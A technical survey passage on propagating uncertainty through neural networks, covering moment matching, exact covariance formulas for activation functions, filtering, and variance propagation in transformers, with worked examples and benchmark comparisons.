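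Probabilistic backpropagation, which José Miguel Hernández-Lobato and Ryan Adams published in 2015, uses moment propagation to learn a Gaussian distribution for every weight. For each training example, a forward pass computes the mean and variance of the output and hence the probability density Q that the network gives to the target. A backward pass then differentiates log Q with respect to each weight's mean m and variance v, and updates them as follows:

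new m = m + v ∂log Q/∂m,

new v = v − v²((∂log Q/∂m)² − 2 ∂log Q/∂v).

Suppose a model has a single weight, y = w + noise. The weight has mean 0 and variance 1, the noise has variance 1, and the observed target is 2. The predicted output then has mean 0 and variance 2, so the derivatives of log Q with respect to the weight's mean and variance are 1 and 0.25. The updated weight has mean 1 and variance 1 − (1 − 0.5) = 0.5, which matches the exact Bayesian posterior. In a network the update is approximate, because Q is computed by moment matching. On ten regression data sets, Hernández-Lobato and Adams found the method much faster than the alternatives and competitive in accuracy.

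In 2018, Jochen Gast and Stefan Roth introduced lightweight probabilistic networks, which have fixed weights but represent each activation by a mean and a variance. Their output layer gives a probability distribution instead of a single prediction. Wright and colleagues point out that the method ignores covariances between units, for which no exact general formula was then available.

*Deterministic Variational Inference for Robust Bayesian Neural Networks* (2018), published at a conference in 2019, returns to distributions over the weights. Its training objective includes the log probability of the data, averaged over these distributions. Earlier methods estimated that average by sampling, which makes the gradients noisy. Deterministic variational inference calculates it by moment propagation, including approximate covariances between units.

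Wright and colleagues compare the computation needed for a layer with n inputs and n outputs. The number of operations is proportional to sn² for sampling, where s is the number of samples, and to n³ for propagating a full covariance matrix. For a layer of 1,000 units, propagating the covariance therefore takes roughly as much computation as drawing 1,000 samples, but it gives gradients without sampling noise.

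### Choosing initial weights is a different calculation

Similar formulas appear in work on how large a network's random initial weights should be. Suppose that the weights have mean zero and variance V_w, and that there are no biases. The rule for random weights then reduces to

Var(pre-activation) = nV_w E(h²),

where n is the number of inputs and E(h²) is their average square. If the previous layer's pre-activations are symmetric around zero with variance q, a ReLU removes half of the average square, so E(h²) = q/2. The variance thus changes by a factor of nV_w/2 at each layer. Kaiming He and colleagues proposed in 2015 to set V_w = 2/n, which keeps it constant. With V_w = 1/n, the variance would halve at every layer and fall to about a millionth of its original value after 20 layers.

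This recursion describes how the pre-activations vary across many untrained networks that receive the same input. It doesn't describe uncertainty about the output of a particular trained network, because the trained weights have either fixed values or a distribution learned from data, and neither is close to independent draws around zero.

The two calculations also differ in how well the independence assumption holds. When the incoming weights of different units are independent and have mean zero, the units' pre-activations are uncorrelated, even if they share inputs. In a trained network the weights have nonzero means, so noise in a shared input produces correlated pre-activations.

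### Testing the independence assumption

Most of the methods in this section carry only variances from one layer to the next and treat the units of a layer as uncorrelated. Kuang and Lin give an example in which this fails. Let X have variance 1, let each of m hidden units copy X exactly, and let the output be the average of the m units. The output equals X, so its variance is 1. If the units are treated as uncorrelated, each contributes 1/m² and the total is 1/m. With 100 units, the calculated standard deviation is a tenth of the true one. The network is linear and all its variables are Gaussian, so the whole error comes from the missing covariances.

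A trained network rarely contains exact copies, but the units in a wide layer often share a few sources of variation. This may explain why the independence assumption underestimated the standard deviations so badly in the iris experiments, where four noisy measurements fed layers of 100 units. Errors of the same sign multiply across successive layers.

The assumption can also make the variance too large. In the two-unit ReLU network, the hidden pre-activations each have variance 0.03 and their covariance is −0.015. The output weights are 2 and −1, and both units are almost always on. The output variance is therefore about

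4 × 0.03 + 0.03 + 2 × 2 × (−1) × (−0.015) = 0.21,

and the standard deviation is 0.46. Leaving out the covariance gives 0.39. If the second output weight were +1, the true standard deviation would be 0.30, but the independence assumption would still give 0.39. It uses only the squares of the weights, so it can't distinguish a network that adds two related signals from one that subtracts them.

Hinton and van Camp's network avoided correlations between hidden units because it had a fixed input and only one hidden layer. Units in a second hidden layer would generally be correlated, even if all the weights were independent, because they would receive the same noisy activations from the first.

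### Why a wrong rule can still train well

Networks trained with inaccurate variance formulas have often made good predictions. One reason is that training can adjust the weights or noise parameters until the calculated variance matches the actual errors. Suppose a network with an output of mean μ_y and variance V_y is trained to minimise

½ log V_y + (d − μ_y)²/(2V_y),

which is minus the log probability of the target d under a Gaussian, apart from a constant. If the variance is the same for every example, the average of this loss is lowest when V_y equals the average squared error, whatever formula produced V_y.

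Suppose a network averages ten copies of a noisy input, and training learns the input's noise variance τ. If the prediction errors have variance 4, the correct value is τ = 4. Assuming the copies are independent gives an output variance of τ/10, so training sets τ to 40. The predicted output variance is then 4, which is correct, but the learned noise variance is ten times too large. If an engineer later installs a sensor with a known noise variance of 1 and enters that value, the predicted output variance will be 0.1 instead of 1.

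Wieczorek, de Andrade and colleagues make this kind of correction explicitly in *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2026). They attribute most of the error in their layer formulas to the Gaussian and independence assumptions. After training, they multiply the variances at certain layers by factors fitted to held-out data and leave all other parameters unchanged. A constant factor can correct an error only if the error is similar for all inputs.

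Frey and Hinton's method works for a different reason. The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is never negative. For any approximate distribution q of the hidden values,

log probability of the data = F + KL divergence from q to the true distribution of the hidden values,

where F is the quantity that training maximises. F is therefore a lower bound on the log probability, however poor q may be. Raising F must either improve the model or bring q closer to the true distribution, and so training favours models whose hidden values really are nearly independent given the data. On the digit images, a network with one layer of ReLU units performed about as well as factor analysis with half as many hidden units on average, although factor analysis computes the covariances exactly.

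In their method, independence holds because q is chosen to have it, and the means and variances under q are exact for ReLU units. The formula for S-shaped units is approximate but also largely safe, because overestimating a variance only lowers F. But if a method chooses independent weights and then wrongly treats the units of deeper layers as independent too, it miscalculates the average log probability of the data, and its objective is no longer a guaranteed lower bound on the true log probability.

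For this reason, good predictions on test data are weak evidence that a propagation formula is accurate. A more direct test is to compare the calculated mean and variance with Monte Carlo results for the same distributions of weights or inputs.

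## Keeping the correlations between units

To carry covariances through a layer, moment matching needs the covariance of the outputs of every pair of units. The linear step is easy, since WSWᵀ gives the exact covariance matrix of the pre-activations. The activation function g is harder. For two jointly Gaussian pre-activations X₁ and X₂,

Cov(g(X₁), g(X₂)) = E(g(X₁)g(X₂)) − E(g(X₁))E(g(X₂)).

The last two averages are the one-dimensional integrals of the previous section. The first is a two-dimensional integral, because it depends on how X₁ and X₂ vary together. It is a function of five numbers (two means, two variances and a covariance), which is too many for a precomputed table like Hinton and van Camp's. A layer of 1,000 units has 499,500 pairs, so integrating numerically over a grid for every pair would be slow.

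For ReLU units, the integral simplifies in polar coordinates if both means are zero. Youngmin Cho and Lawrence Saul published the formula in 2009. It suits networks with random weights, because their pre-activations average zero over random draws of the weights. The means are rarely zero in a trained network, so deterministic variational inference used an approximation based on the limits of zero and very large means.

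### A series in the correlation

In 2024, Wright and colleagues gave a general solution. Let m₁ and m₂ be the mean outputs of the two units, σ₁ and σ₂ the standard deviations of their pre-activations, and ρ the correlation between the pre-activations. Then

Cov(g(X₁), g(X₂)) = ρσ₁σ₂m₁′m₂′ + (ρ²/2)σ₁²σ₂²m₁″m₂″ + (ρ³/6)σ₁³σ₂³m₁‴m₂‴ + …,

where each prime is a derivative of the mean output with respect to the mean of the pre-activation. The proof uses the Fourier transform, which turns averaging over Gaussian noise into multiplication. After the transform, ρ appears only in one exponential factor. Expanding that factor in powers of ρ splits each term into a part for the first unit and a part for the second, so one-dimensional averages are enough.

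The first term resembles first-order propagation, but it uses the average slope of g over the noise instead of the slope at the mean. The product ρσ₁σ₂ is the covariance of the pre-activations, and m′ is the average slope, because raising the mean moves every draw by the same amount. For a ReLU, the average slope is Φ(μ/σ), the probability that the unit is on.

In the two-unit ReLU network with four times the original noise, the tangent gave an output standard deviation of 1.833 instead of 1.446. Each pre-activation has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.693, and their covariance is −0.24. Each unit is on with probability 0.765, so the first term is −0.24 × 0.765² = −0.140. The single-unit formula gives each hidden unit a variance of 0.310. The output is twice the first unit minus the second.

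| Calculation | Covariance of hidden units | Output standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Tangent | −0.2400 | 1.833 |
| Exact variances, no covariance | 0 | 1.246 |
| Series, one term | −0.1404 | 1.454 |
| Series, two terms | −0.1347 | 1.446 |
| Exact | −0.1352 | 1.446 |

Truncating the series matters most when the correlation is strong, since the kth term contains ρᵏ. For two ReLU units whose pre-activations have mean 0 and variance 1, the first term alone is 14 percent too low at ρ = 0.5 and 27 percent too low at ρ = 1. Adding the second term reduces the error at ρ = 1 to 3 percent.

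Wright and colleagues measured the ReLU error at ρ = 0.5 and unit variance, with both means between −5 and 5. The largest error was 0.020 with one term of the series and 0.0004 with four, compared with 0.116 for the approximation in deterministic variational inference. The series works for any activation function whose mean output has known derivatives, but these have to be worked out for each function.

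They also tested the series method on whole networks, against 75,000 random draws. In fully connected ReLU networks with random weights, the true output variance was on average 1.0 percent above the prediction with four layers and 1.6 percent above it with eight. For a trained digit classifier, the gap was between 0.1 and 0.9 percent for the ten outputs. These small errors were all underestimates of the variance. An earlier method by Bibi and colleagues (2018), which replaces the network with a piecewise-linear approximation, had average gaps of 7 to 22 percent on the random networks and 38 to 73 percent on the classifier.

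More accurate covariances helped less in training. When Wright and colleagues used the series to train small Bayesian networks, the fit to test data improved modestly on average but worsened slightly on some data sets. One would expect this if training compensates for errors in the variance formula.

### A closed formula for ReLU units

In January 2026, Andrew Thompson and Miles McCrory of the NPL removed the need for a series in the ReLU case. Their formula in *Uncertainty propagation through trained multi-layer perceptrons* uses r₁ = μ₁/σ₁, r₂ = μ₂/σ₂ and two further quantities:

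a = (r₁ − ρr₂)/√(1 − ρ²) and b = (r₂ − ρr₁)/√(1 − ρ²).

The average product of the two outputs is

μ₂σ₁φ(r₁)Φ(b) + μ₁σ₂φ(r₂)Φ(a) + σ₁σ₂(1 − ρ²)φ₂ + (μ₁μ₂ + ρσ₁σ₂)Φ₂.

Here Φ₂ is the probability that both units are on, and φ₂ is the joint density of two standard normal variables with correlation ρ, evaluated at r₁ and r₂. If both units are almost always on, Φ₂ is close to 1 and the other three terms vanish. That leaves μ₁μ₂ + ρσ₁σ₂, so the covariance is unchanged, as expected.

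In the example above, both units are on with probability 0.544 and the formula gives an average product of 0.2193. Subtracting the product of the means, 0.595² = 0.3545, gives the covariance of −0.1352 in the table.

The formula is closed in that it uses only standard functions, but software still has to compute Φ₂ numerically. Kuang and Lin warn that many packages do this by random sampling, which is too slow here, so they use a one-dimensional integral evaluated at ten points.

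When ρ is 1 or −1, a and b involve division by zero, so Thompson and McCrory derive separate formulas for those cases. These cases arise when a network has only one uncertain input, because every pre-activation in the first layer is then a multiple of that input plus a constant.

They checked the result on a network that estimates the health of lithium-ion batteries from electrical impedance measurements. The network has two inputs, whose errors come from temperature fluctuations, and 12 hidden units. For each of 40 test points, they compared the formula's mean and variance with Monte Carlo estimates. The table gives the root-mean-square differences.

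| Monte Carlo draws | Difference in mean | Difference in variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0022 | 0.00031 |
| 10,000 | 0.00065 | 0.00011 |
| 100,000 | 0.00020 | 0.000033 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000068 | 0.000010 |

Both differences shrink almost exactly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of draws, as Monte Carlo error does. An error in the formula would have made them level off. The test therefore confirms the algebra, but it doesn't show how much worse the tangent approximation would have been on this network.

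When its input is normal, a ReLU's output is what statisticians call a normal variable censored at zero, and they had studied its moments long before. Kuang and Lin cite a 1990 paper by Bengt Muthén for another derivation of the same formula.

### Other activations and residual layers

Kuang and Lin derived exact covariances for five activation functions: ReLU, GELU, the threshold, the sine and an S-shaped curve based on Φ. The sine shows most simply how the two-dimensional integral can disappear. A trigonometric identity gives

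sin X₁ sin X₂ = ½cos(X₁ − X₂) − ½cos(X₁ + X₂).

The sum and difference of two jointly Gaussian variables are also Gaussian, so two one-dimensional averages, one over the sum and one over the difference, give the answer. For a Gaussian Z with mean μ and variance v, the average of cos Z is e^(−v/2) cos μ.

For the curve Φ, they introduce two independent standard normal variables Z₁ and Z₂. The average of Φ(X₁)Φ(X₂) is then the probability that Z₁ < X₁ and Z₂ < X₂, which is a value of Φ₂. GELU is xΦ(x), so it needs one more tool, Stein's identity for jointly Gaussian variables:

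Cov(g(X₁), X₂) = Cov(X₁, X₂) E(g′(X₁)).

The ReLU formula follows as a limit, because GELU(cx)/c approaches ReLU(x) as c grows. The threshold is the corresponding limit of Φ(cx).

Stein's identity also applies to residual layers, which add a copy of the layer's input, sometimes multiplied by a matrix, to the activated units. The output covariance must include the covariance between the copy and the activations. For the layer y = x + ReLU(x), with x standard normal, x has variance 1 and ReLU(x) has variance 0.341. The average slope of the ReLU is ½, so its covariance with x is also ½, and the variance of y is 1 + 0.341 + 2 × ½ = 2.341. Treating the two parts as independent would give 1.341.

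### The rate at which the error shrinks

Suppose the input's standard deviation is proportional to 1/λ, so that a larger λ means less noise. In this notation, the errors that Kuang and Lin derived for a single smooth function are of order λ⁻⁴ for the Gaussian with the exact mean and covariance, and generally λ⁻² for the tangent's. To see where the fourth power comes from, expand one of their smooth test functions around the output's mean and compare its average under the true distribution and under the matched Gaussian:

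- The constant terms are the same, and the linear and quadratic terms agree because the means and covariances match.
- The cubic term depends on the skewness of the output. To first order the output is a linear function of Gaussian noise, which has no skewness. The leading contribution combines two linear factors, each of order λ⁻¹, with one curvature factor of order λ⁻², so it is of order λ⁻⁴.
- The remainder involves fourth powers of the deviation and is also of order λ⁻⁴.

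The tangent's missing mean shift already makes the linear terms differ, by an amount of order λ⁻².

A second theorem extends the result to networks with any fixed number of layers. At each layer, the total error is at most a constant C times the previous layer's error, plus a new error of order λ⁻⁴, so the total stays of order λ⁻⁴ at any depth. However, C depends on the size of the weights, and the constants multiply across layers. If C were 3 at every layer, the bound would allow an error from the first of 20 layers to grow by a factor of 3¹⁹, or about a billion. The theorem therefore guarantees that the error falls at least this fast as the noise shrinks, but not that it is small at a given noise level.

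It requires a Gaussian input and an activation function whose first four derivatives are bounded. GELU, the sine and the Φ curve qualify, but ReLU and the threshold do not. For a single ReLU with its mean at the kink, the same expansion gives moment matching an error of order λ⁻³, because the output stays skewed however small the noise is. Moment matching still helps, since the tangent's error is of order λ⁻¹.

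### Tests on random networks

Kuang and Lin compared the methods on 36 kinds of random network with three inputs and one output. Half had five hidden layers of 400 units and half had 20 layers of 100. The set covered all five activation functions, with and without residual connections. Some networks kept their random initial weights and others were fitted to ten random data points. Each kind was tested on independent Gaussian inputs with variances of 0.01, 1 and 100, which makes 108 cases.

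For each case they estimated the true mean and variance from about 1.3 million simulated inputs, then calculated the KL divergence between the Gaussian with those moments and each method's predicted Gaussian. The table shows the median ratio of each method's divergence to that of moment matching at the largest input variance.

| Method | Median ratio |
|---|---|
| Unscented transform, original version | about 33 |
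| Tangent | about 340 |
| Unscented transform, newer version | about 2,000 |

When errors are small, the KL divergence is proportional to their square, so a ratio of 340 would mean errors about 18 times as large. But the tangent's errors are often not small here, and when a method greatly overstates the variance, the divergence grows only with the logarithm of the overstatement. The ratio can therefore understate how much larger the tangent's errors are. The tangent's median also leaves out the four threshold networks, where its predicted variance is zero and the divergence is infinite.

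Moment matching was more accurate in all 32 remaining cases even at the smallest variance, where the tangent should do best. The largest variance is a stress test because the inputs have a standard deviation of 10, while the networks were fitted only to data with a standard deviation of 1. The ratios show which method is better under heavy noise, but not how much a user would gain on a real network with a good sensor.

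Kuang and Lin also ran a test on Bayesian networks with one hidden layer of GELU units, trained on eleven regression data sets. They trained the networks by Monte Carlo so that the weights could not adapt to any formula's errors, and used a million draws of the weights as the reference. The series of Wright and colleagues became more accurate with each of its first five terms, and the exact formulas reduced the KL divergence by a further factor of about ten.

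This gain probably has little to do with correlations between units, because the hidden units here are independent, as they were in Hinton and van Camp's network. The series still matters because Wright and colleagues had no closed formula for the variance of a GELU unit, so they computed it from the series at ρ = 1, where convergence is slowest.

### Correlations between a state and a measurement

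A Kalman filter corrects its estimate of a hidden state using the covariance between the state and the predicted measurement. Kuang and Lin (2025), in *Assumed Density Filtering and Smoothing with Neural Network Surrogate Models*, obtain this covariance from the residual formulas by building a network that outputs both its input and its prediction.

They tested the filter on a noisy version of the Lorenz system, observing only one of its three variables. Earlier studies used time steps of 0.01 or less, which keep each step nearly linear. They used a step of 1, about the time the system takes to complete one circuit of its path. The table gives the root-mean-square errors in the state.

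| Method | Before the measurement | After it | With later measurements too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moment matching | 15.2 | 9.8 | 9.6 |
| Best unscented filter | 16.2 | 12.5 | 14.9 |
| Tangent | 21.4 | 71.1 | 72.3 |

Data make the tangent filter's estimates worse, because it uses the wrong covariance for each correction. It is less accurate than reporting the same state at every step. The independence assumption instead sets the covariance between state and measurement to zero, so the measurements never change the estimate.

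### Activations are not Gaussian

With Gaussian inputs and fixed weights, the formulas give the exact mean and covariance of the first hidden layer's activations, and therefore of the second layer's pre-activations. For a network with one hidden layer, the output's mean and variance are exact. In deeper networks, the results become approximate at the second activation function, because the formula is derived for Gaussian pre-activations and the second layer's are not Gaussian.

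Kuang and Lin give an example with two threshold units in a row. The first outputs 2 if a standard normal input is positive and 0 otherwise. The second outputs α if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. Since the first unit never outputs more than 2, the second always outputs 0. But moment matching replaces the first unit's output with a Gaussian of mean 1 and variance 1, which exceeds 3 with probability 0.023. With α = 1,000, moment matching gives the second unit's output a mean of 23 and a standard deviation of 149, when both are actually 0.

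ReLU units can show the opposite error. If X is standard normal, let h = ReLU(X) and y = ReLU(h − 1). Moment matching treats h as Gaussian with mean 0.399 and variance 0.341, and gives y a mean of 0.046 and a standard deviation of 0.148. The true values are 0.083 and 0.262. The matched Gaussian puts some probability below zero, where h has none, and too little in the upper tail, the only part of the distribution that affects y.

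Making the layer wider does not fix this if the units rise and fall together. The average of a hundred copies of h is just as skewed as h, and a network with one or two noisy inputs may come close to that case. Wright and colleagues got accurate results on random fully connected networks, but they used 100 noisy inputs and random weights, which are favourable conditions.

A Gaussian with the exact mean and variance can still misrepresent the output distribution. In *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions*, Thompson, St-Onge and colleagues (2026) compared the true output distribution with the matched Gaussian for networks in which only the last hidden layer has uncertain weights, using layers of 8 to 256 units. The Gaussian had the right mean but too little probability in the tails. With 128 units, the total variation distance between the two distributions averaged 0.017 but reached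 0.064 at the worst input. The errors were largest where training data were scarce, which is where users most need the error bars.

In a model of French motor insurance claims, Gaussian moment matching understated the probability of a claim above 80,000 euros by a factor of about 100 million for a driver with a poor record. The network predicts the logarithm of the claim, so small errors in the tail of its output become very large. A simulation with 1,000 draws was equally wrong, and simulation needed 100 billion draws to reach the exact answer.

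That answer came from characteristic functions. The characteristic function of X is the average of e^(itX) as a function of the real number t, and it determines the whole distribution. For a sum of independent terms, it is the product of the terms' characteristic functions, so the method needs no Gaussian assumption. But the product rule requires independent units. Thompson, St-Onge and colleagues call the inability to track correlations the method's greatest limitation, and it restricts them to one uncertain layer.

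### Memory and running time compared with a Jacobian

Kuang and Lin say that moment matching and linearisation both take computation on the order of the cube of the layer width. This is true if linearisation also carries a full covariance matrix from layer to layer, but a network with few outputs doesn't need that matrix if it uses the reverse passes described earlier.

For the earlier network with 1,000 inputs, five hidden layers of 1,000 units and 10 outputs, computing the Jacobian and the product J Σ Jᵀ takes about 120 million operations. In moment matching, computing WSWᵀ takes 4 billion operations per hidden layer, or 20 billion for all five. That is about 170 times as many, not counting the pairwise formulas. A simple input covariance saves little computation, because the activation functions usually produce a full covariance matrix in the first hidden layer even if only a few directions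 of the input are noisy.

Memory is often the tighter limit. A covariance matrix for 1,000 units has a million entries, compared with 10,000 in the Jacobian, but it still takes up only 8 megabytes in double precision. An image network layer with 64 channels of 32 by 32 pixels has 65,536 units, so its covariance matrix has 4.3 billion entries and takes up 17 gigabytes in single precision. A reverse pass only has to store the activations.

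Kuang and Lin also compared moment matching with sampling. On residual GELU networks with layers of 400 units, moment matching took 0.088 seconds, while sampling with 65,536 simulated inputs took 1.79 seconds. On the deeper, narrower networks, the times were 0.024 and 0.88 seconds. At the same speed per draw, about 3,200 draws would take as long as moment matching on the wide network and would estimate the variance of a roughly Gaussian output to within about 2.5 percent.

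A compromise is to keep only some of the covariances. *Cheap and Deterministic Inference for Deep State-Space Models of Interacting Dynamical Systems* (2023) applies moment propagation to groups of interacting agents. The computation for the full covariance matrix grows with the cube of the number of agents, so the method uses sparse approximations that set many of its entries to zero.

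## Variance propagation in transformers

Transformers, which underlie most language models and many image models, are usually too wide for full covariance matrices. ViT-Base, a standard image transformer, divides a picture into 196 patches and represents each patch with 768 numbers. A covariance matrix for one patch takes 768 times as much memory as the patch's numbers, and one for all the patches together takes about 150,000 times as much as all their numbers. The methods in this section therefore carry only variances into the attention layers.

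A transformer represents each token, such as a piece of a word or a patch of an image, by a vector. Attention updates each token with information from the others:

1. Three linear layers turn each token's vector into a query q, a key k and a value v.
2. For tokens t and s, the logit is e_ts = q_t·k_s/√d, where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up, and d is the number of entries.
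3. The softmax function turns the logits for token t into attention weights, a_ts = exp(e_ts)/Σ_r exp(e_tr), which are positive and sum to 1.
4. The output for token t is the weighted average Σ_s a_ts v_s.

Each transformer block combines attention with feed-forward layers that process every token separately. Residual connections add the input of the attention and feed-forward parts to their outputs, and normalisation layers keep the size of the vectors steady.

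*Streamlining Prediction in Bayesian Deep Learning* (Li, Klasson et al., 2024) propagates weight uncertainty through transformers, approximating every activation function with its tangent. In June 2026, Wieczorek et al. replaced some of these tangents with more accurate approximations. *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (Bergna, Depeweg et al., 2026) keeps the weights fixed and treats the activation functions as uncertain instead. A unit's uncertainty then grows as the layer's pre-activations move away from those the network produced on its training data.

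### Products, softmax and normalisation

The queries, keys and values all come from the same uncertain vectors, so the product rule for independent quantities doesn't apply to them. Suppose a token attends to itself, and its query and key both equal x, a standard normal variable. Their product is x², which has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2. The rule for independent quantities gives a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

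Softmax couples its outputs, because raising one weight lowers the others. Its Jacobian has entries s_k(1 − s_k) on the diagonal and −s_k s_i elsewhere, where s_k is the kth weight. If the logits have independent errors with variances vᵢ, first-order propagation gives

Var(s_k) ≈ s_k²[(1 − s_k)²v_k + Σ_{i≠k} sᵢ²vᵢ].

For two equal logits, each with variance 1, the formula gives each weight a variance of 0.125, while the exact value for independent Gaussian errors is 0.068. The errors are rarely independent, because every logit for token t uses the same query. If both logits had exactly the same error, the formula would still give 0.125, but the weights would not change, since adding a constant to every logit has no effect on softmax.

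**Normalisation.** Layer normalisation subtracts the average m of a token's D features, divides by their standard deviation s, and applies a learned scale and shift. Both m and s are uncertain when the features are. Li and colleagues treat the operation as linear, which requires fixing s at the value it has for the mean features. Wieczorek and colleagues instead replace s² by its average,

E(s²) = s²(μ) + (1 − 1/D)V̄,

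where s²(μ) is the value at the mean features and V̄ is the average variance of the features.

Suppose D is large, s²(μ) is 1 and every feature has variance 3, so that E(s²) is about 4. For a feature whose mean is 2 above the average, fixing s at 1 gives an output mean of 2 and a variance of 3. Replacing s² with its average instead gives a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.75. Before the learned scale and shift, the squared outputs of layer normalisation always average 1 across features. The second rule satisfies this, since the squared means average 0.25 and the variances average 0.75, which add up to 1. The first rule gives a total of 4, so it overstates both the variance and the size of the mean. Wieczorek and colleagues also report this in an appendix, although they call the variance an underestimate in their main text.

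Neither rule accounts for s varying together with the features. If the whole vector grows or shrinks by a random 10 percent, normalisation removes all of that variation, but both rules would still assign a standard deviation of about 0.2 to a feature with an output of 2.

RMSNorm, a variant of layer normalization common in language models, divides by the root-mean-square of the features without subtracting their average. Bergna and colleagues scale the uncertainty using the average square of the features, including their variances. They leave the mean output unchanged to preserve the network's original predictions.

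The table summarises these choices.

| Component | Li and colleagues | Bergna and colleagues | Wieczorek and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation function | Tangent | Tangent | Exact or near-exact Gaussian moments |
| Normalisation | Scale fixed at the mean features | Average scale, for the variance only | Average scale, for mean and variance |
| Attention weights | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |

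For residual connections, Li and colleagues and Wieczorek and colleagues add the variances of the two parts as if they were independent. In the earlier example of x + ReLU(x), this gave a variance of 1.341 instead of 2.341. Li and colleagues call the assumption potentially harmful.

### Fixed or uncertain attention weights

If the attention weights are fixed, attention is a linear layer, and with independent values

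Var(y_t) = Σ_s a_ts² Var(v_s).

The alternative is to propagate the uncertainty of the queries and keys as well. Bergna and colleagues work out how to do this in three steps. The product rule gives the variance of each logit, the softmax formula above turns it into a variance for each attention weight, and the product rule then combines weights and values:

Var(y_t) = Σ_s [Var(a_ts)v_s² + a_ts² Var(v_s) + Var(a_ts)Var(v_s)].

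Only the softmax step is first-order. The product rule is exact for independent quantities, but the quantities here are not independent.

Suppose two tokens have exactly known values, and their attention weights are each ½ with a standard deviation of 0.1. If one weight rises, the other falls by the same amount, so the error in the output is the error in one weight times the difference between the values.

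| Values | True standard deviation | Weights fixed | Weights uncertain, covariance dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 11 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.49 |
| 10 and −10 | 2 | 0 | 1.41 |

Holding the weights fixed misses all of the uncertainty in both rows. Propagating the uncertainty without covariances gives fifteen times the correct amount in the first row and too little in the second. The first case can easily arise because the values may share a large common part, which a weighted average leaves unchanged.

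Bergna and colleagues chose fixed attention weights. They found that variances could grow quickly with the number of layers if the weights were uncertain, because each layer multiplies uncertainty in the attention weights by uncertainty in the queries, keys and values. For example, doubling every input variance quadruples the term Var(q)Var(k). Tracking full covariances could address this, but they judged it intractable for a model as wide as LLaMA-3.2-3B, which has 3,072 features per token. They thought low-rank covariances would either leave the growth in place or also take too much computation. Using fixed weights is also much faster. It assumes that the network attends to the right tokens and that only the values it reads from them are uncertain.

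Covariances are still needed when the attention weights are fixed. When the uncertainty comes from the network's parameters, every token's value is computed with the same uncertain matrix, so the values have correlated errors. As with the averaged copies in an earlier example, ignoring this correlation makes the calculated standard deviation 14 times too small when attention is spread equally over 196 nearly identical patches.

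Using the Jacobian of the whole network avoids these errors. Automatic differentiation follows every path from a weight or input to the output, including those through the queries and keys, so the couplings are correct to first order. This linear approximation omits the shift in the mean and all other higher-order effects.

Exact moments for attention would need a new derivation. Kuang and Lin found closed formulas for several activation functions, but say these do not cover softmax or attention, which "appears to remain an open problem". Wieczorek and colleagues later used Kuang and Lin's formula for GELU units but still held the attention weights fixed. Even with two tokens, each weight is a logistic function of the difference between two logits, and the average of a logistic function over a Gaussian has no simple formula. The logits are also not Gaussian, because they are sums of products.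 Approximate formulas for softmax exist, and Li and colleagues suggest one as a possible remedy.

Sampling is another way to let uncertainty affect attention. *UAT-LITE* (Hossain, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) runs a text classifier several times with dropout on and measures how much each token's initial vector varies. It then shrinks the attention logits of tokens whose vectors vary more. With the default setting, this spreads those tokens' attention more evenly over the sequence. The method reduced the average calibration error on three language tasks from 10.7 to 9.6 percent, but simply rescaling the final logits worked better on data like the training data.

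### Comparisons with sampled predictions

Li and colleagues tested their method on ViT-Base and GPT-2. They treated either the attention or the feed-forward layers as uncertain, and only in the last two blocks of ViT-Base and the last four of GPT-2. The weight distributions came from a Laplace approximation or from variational training, which learns a mean and variance for each weight. They compared their method with sampling the weights 50 times and, for the Laplace approximation, also with the linearised network.

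Their main calibration score is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. If a model is 90 percent confident in a group of answers and 80 percent of them are right, the gap for that group is 10 percentage points. The table lists accuracy and then ECE, both in percent, for the Laplace approximation. CIFAR-100 contains small photographs, DTD contains images of textures, and the GPT-2 tasks each have two possible answers.

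| Model and task | 50 weight draws | Linearised network | Propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, CIFAR-100 | 87.7, 11.4 | 87.8, 8.1 | 87.9, 1.7 |
| ViT, DTD | 72.0, 30.8 | 72.5, 27.5 | 72.5, 4.1 |
| GPT-2, BoolQ | 60.6, 3.0 | 67.8, 9.0 | 62.2, 2.7 |
| GPT-2, WiC | 51.1, 9.7 | 63.0, 11.7 | 50.0, 2.4 |
| GPT-2, MRPC | 66.5, 8.0 | 72.0, 11.1 | 41.6, 10.9 |

The design of the image comparison favours propagation in two ways. Li and colleagues fitted a scaling factor for the predicted variance on validation data, a step they describe only for their own method. Sampling from a Laplace approximation is also a weak baseline, for the reasons given earlier. With variational training, propagation had a smaller advantage in ECE, with 2.3 against 4.7 percent on CIFAR-100 and no difference on a set of artistic images.

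The language results are poor. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, propagation has the lowest ECE of the three methods, but its accuracy is no better than chance. Its ECE can still be low because a classifier that is always 50 percent confident and right half the time is perfectly calibrated. Propagation's average negative log-likelihood is 0.694, almost the same as the 0.693 obtained by always giving both answers a probability of ½.

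On MRPC, accuracy fell to 41.6 percent, although the tangent approximation leaves the mean logits unchanged. One possible cause is the last step, which turns uncertain logits into probabilities. The usual extension of MacKay's moderated output, which Bergna and colleagues write out, divides each mean logit by √(1 + πv/8), where v is its variance, before applying softmax. Suppose the first logit has mean 2 and variance 20, and the second has mean 1 and variance 0. The first then falls to 0.67 while the second stays at 1, which reverses the prediction. Averaging the probabilities exactly would still favour the first class.

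Li and colleagues also tested their tangent rule on small image classifiers, comparing it with moment matching that used approximate covariances. The tangent rule did better on nearly every measure. On handwritten digits, moment matching was right 95 percent of the time but had an expected calibration error of 50 percent, so its confidence must have been far too low. Moment matching treats the activation function more accurately but gave worse predictions here, perhaps because the weight distribution was itself too wide.

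Wieczorek and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about the tangent, using variationally trained weights. They tested a convolutional network and several transformers on six benchmarks, including questions about images. Besides ECE, they measured how many questions a model could answer with an error rate of at most 1 percent if it declined the ones it was least certain about. That number depends on how well the uncertainties rank the questions. The table gives averages over the six benchmarks, with running time relative to a single draw of the weights.

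| Method | Time | Accuracy | ECE | Answered at 1% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean weights only | 0.9 | 78.4% | 5.4% | 25.9% |
| Mean weights, rescaled logits | 0.9 | 78.4% | 3.0% | 25.9% |
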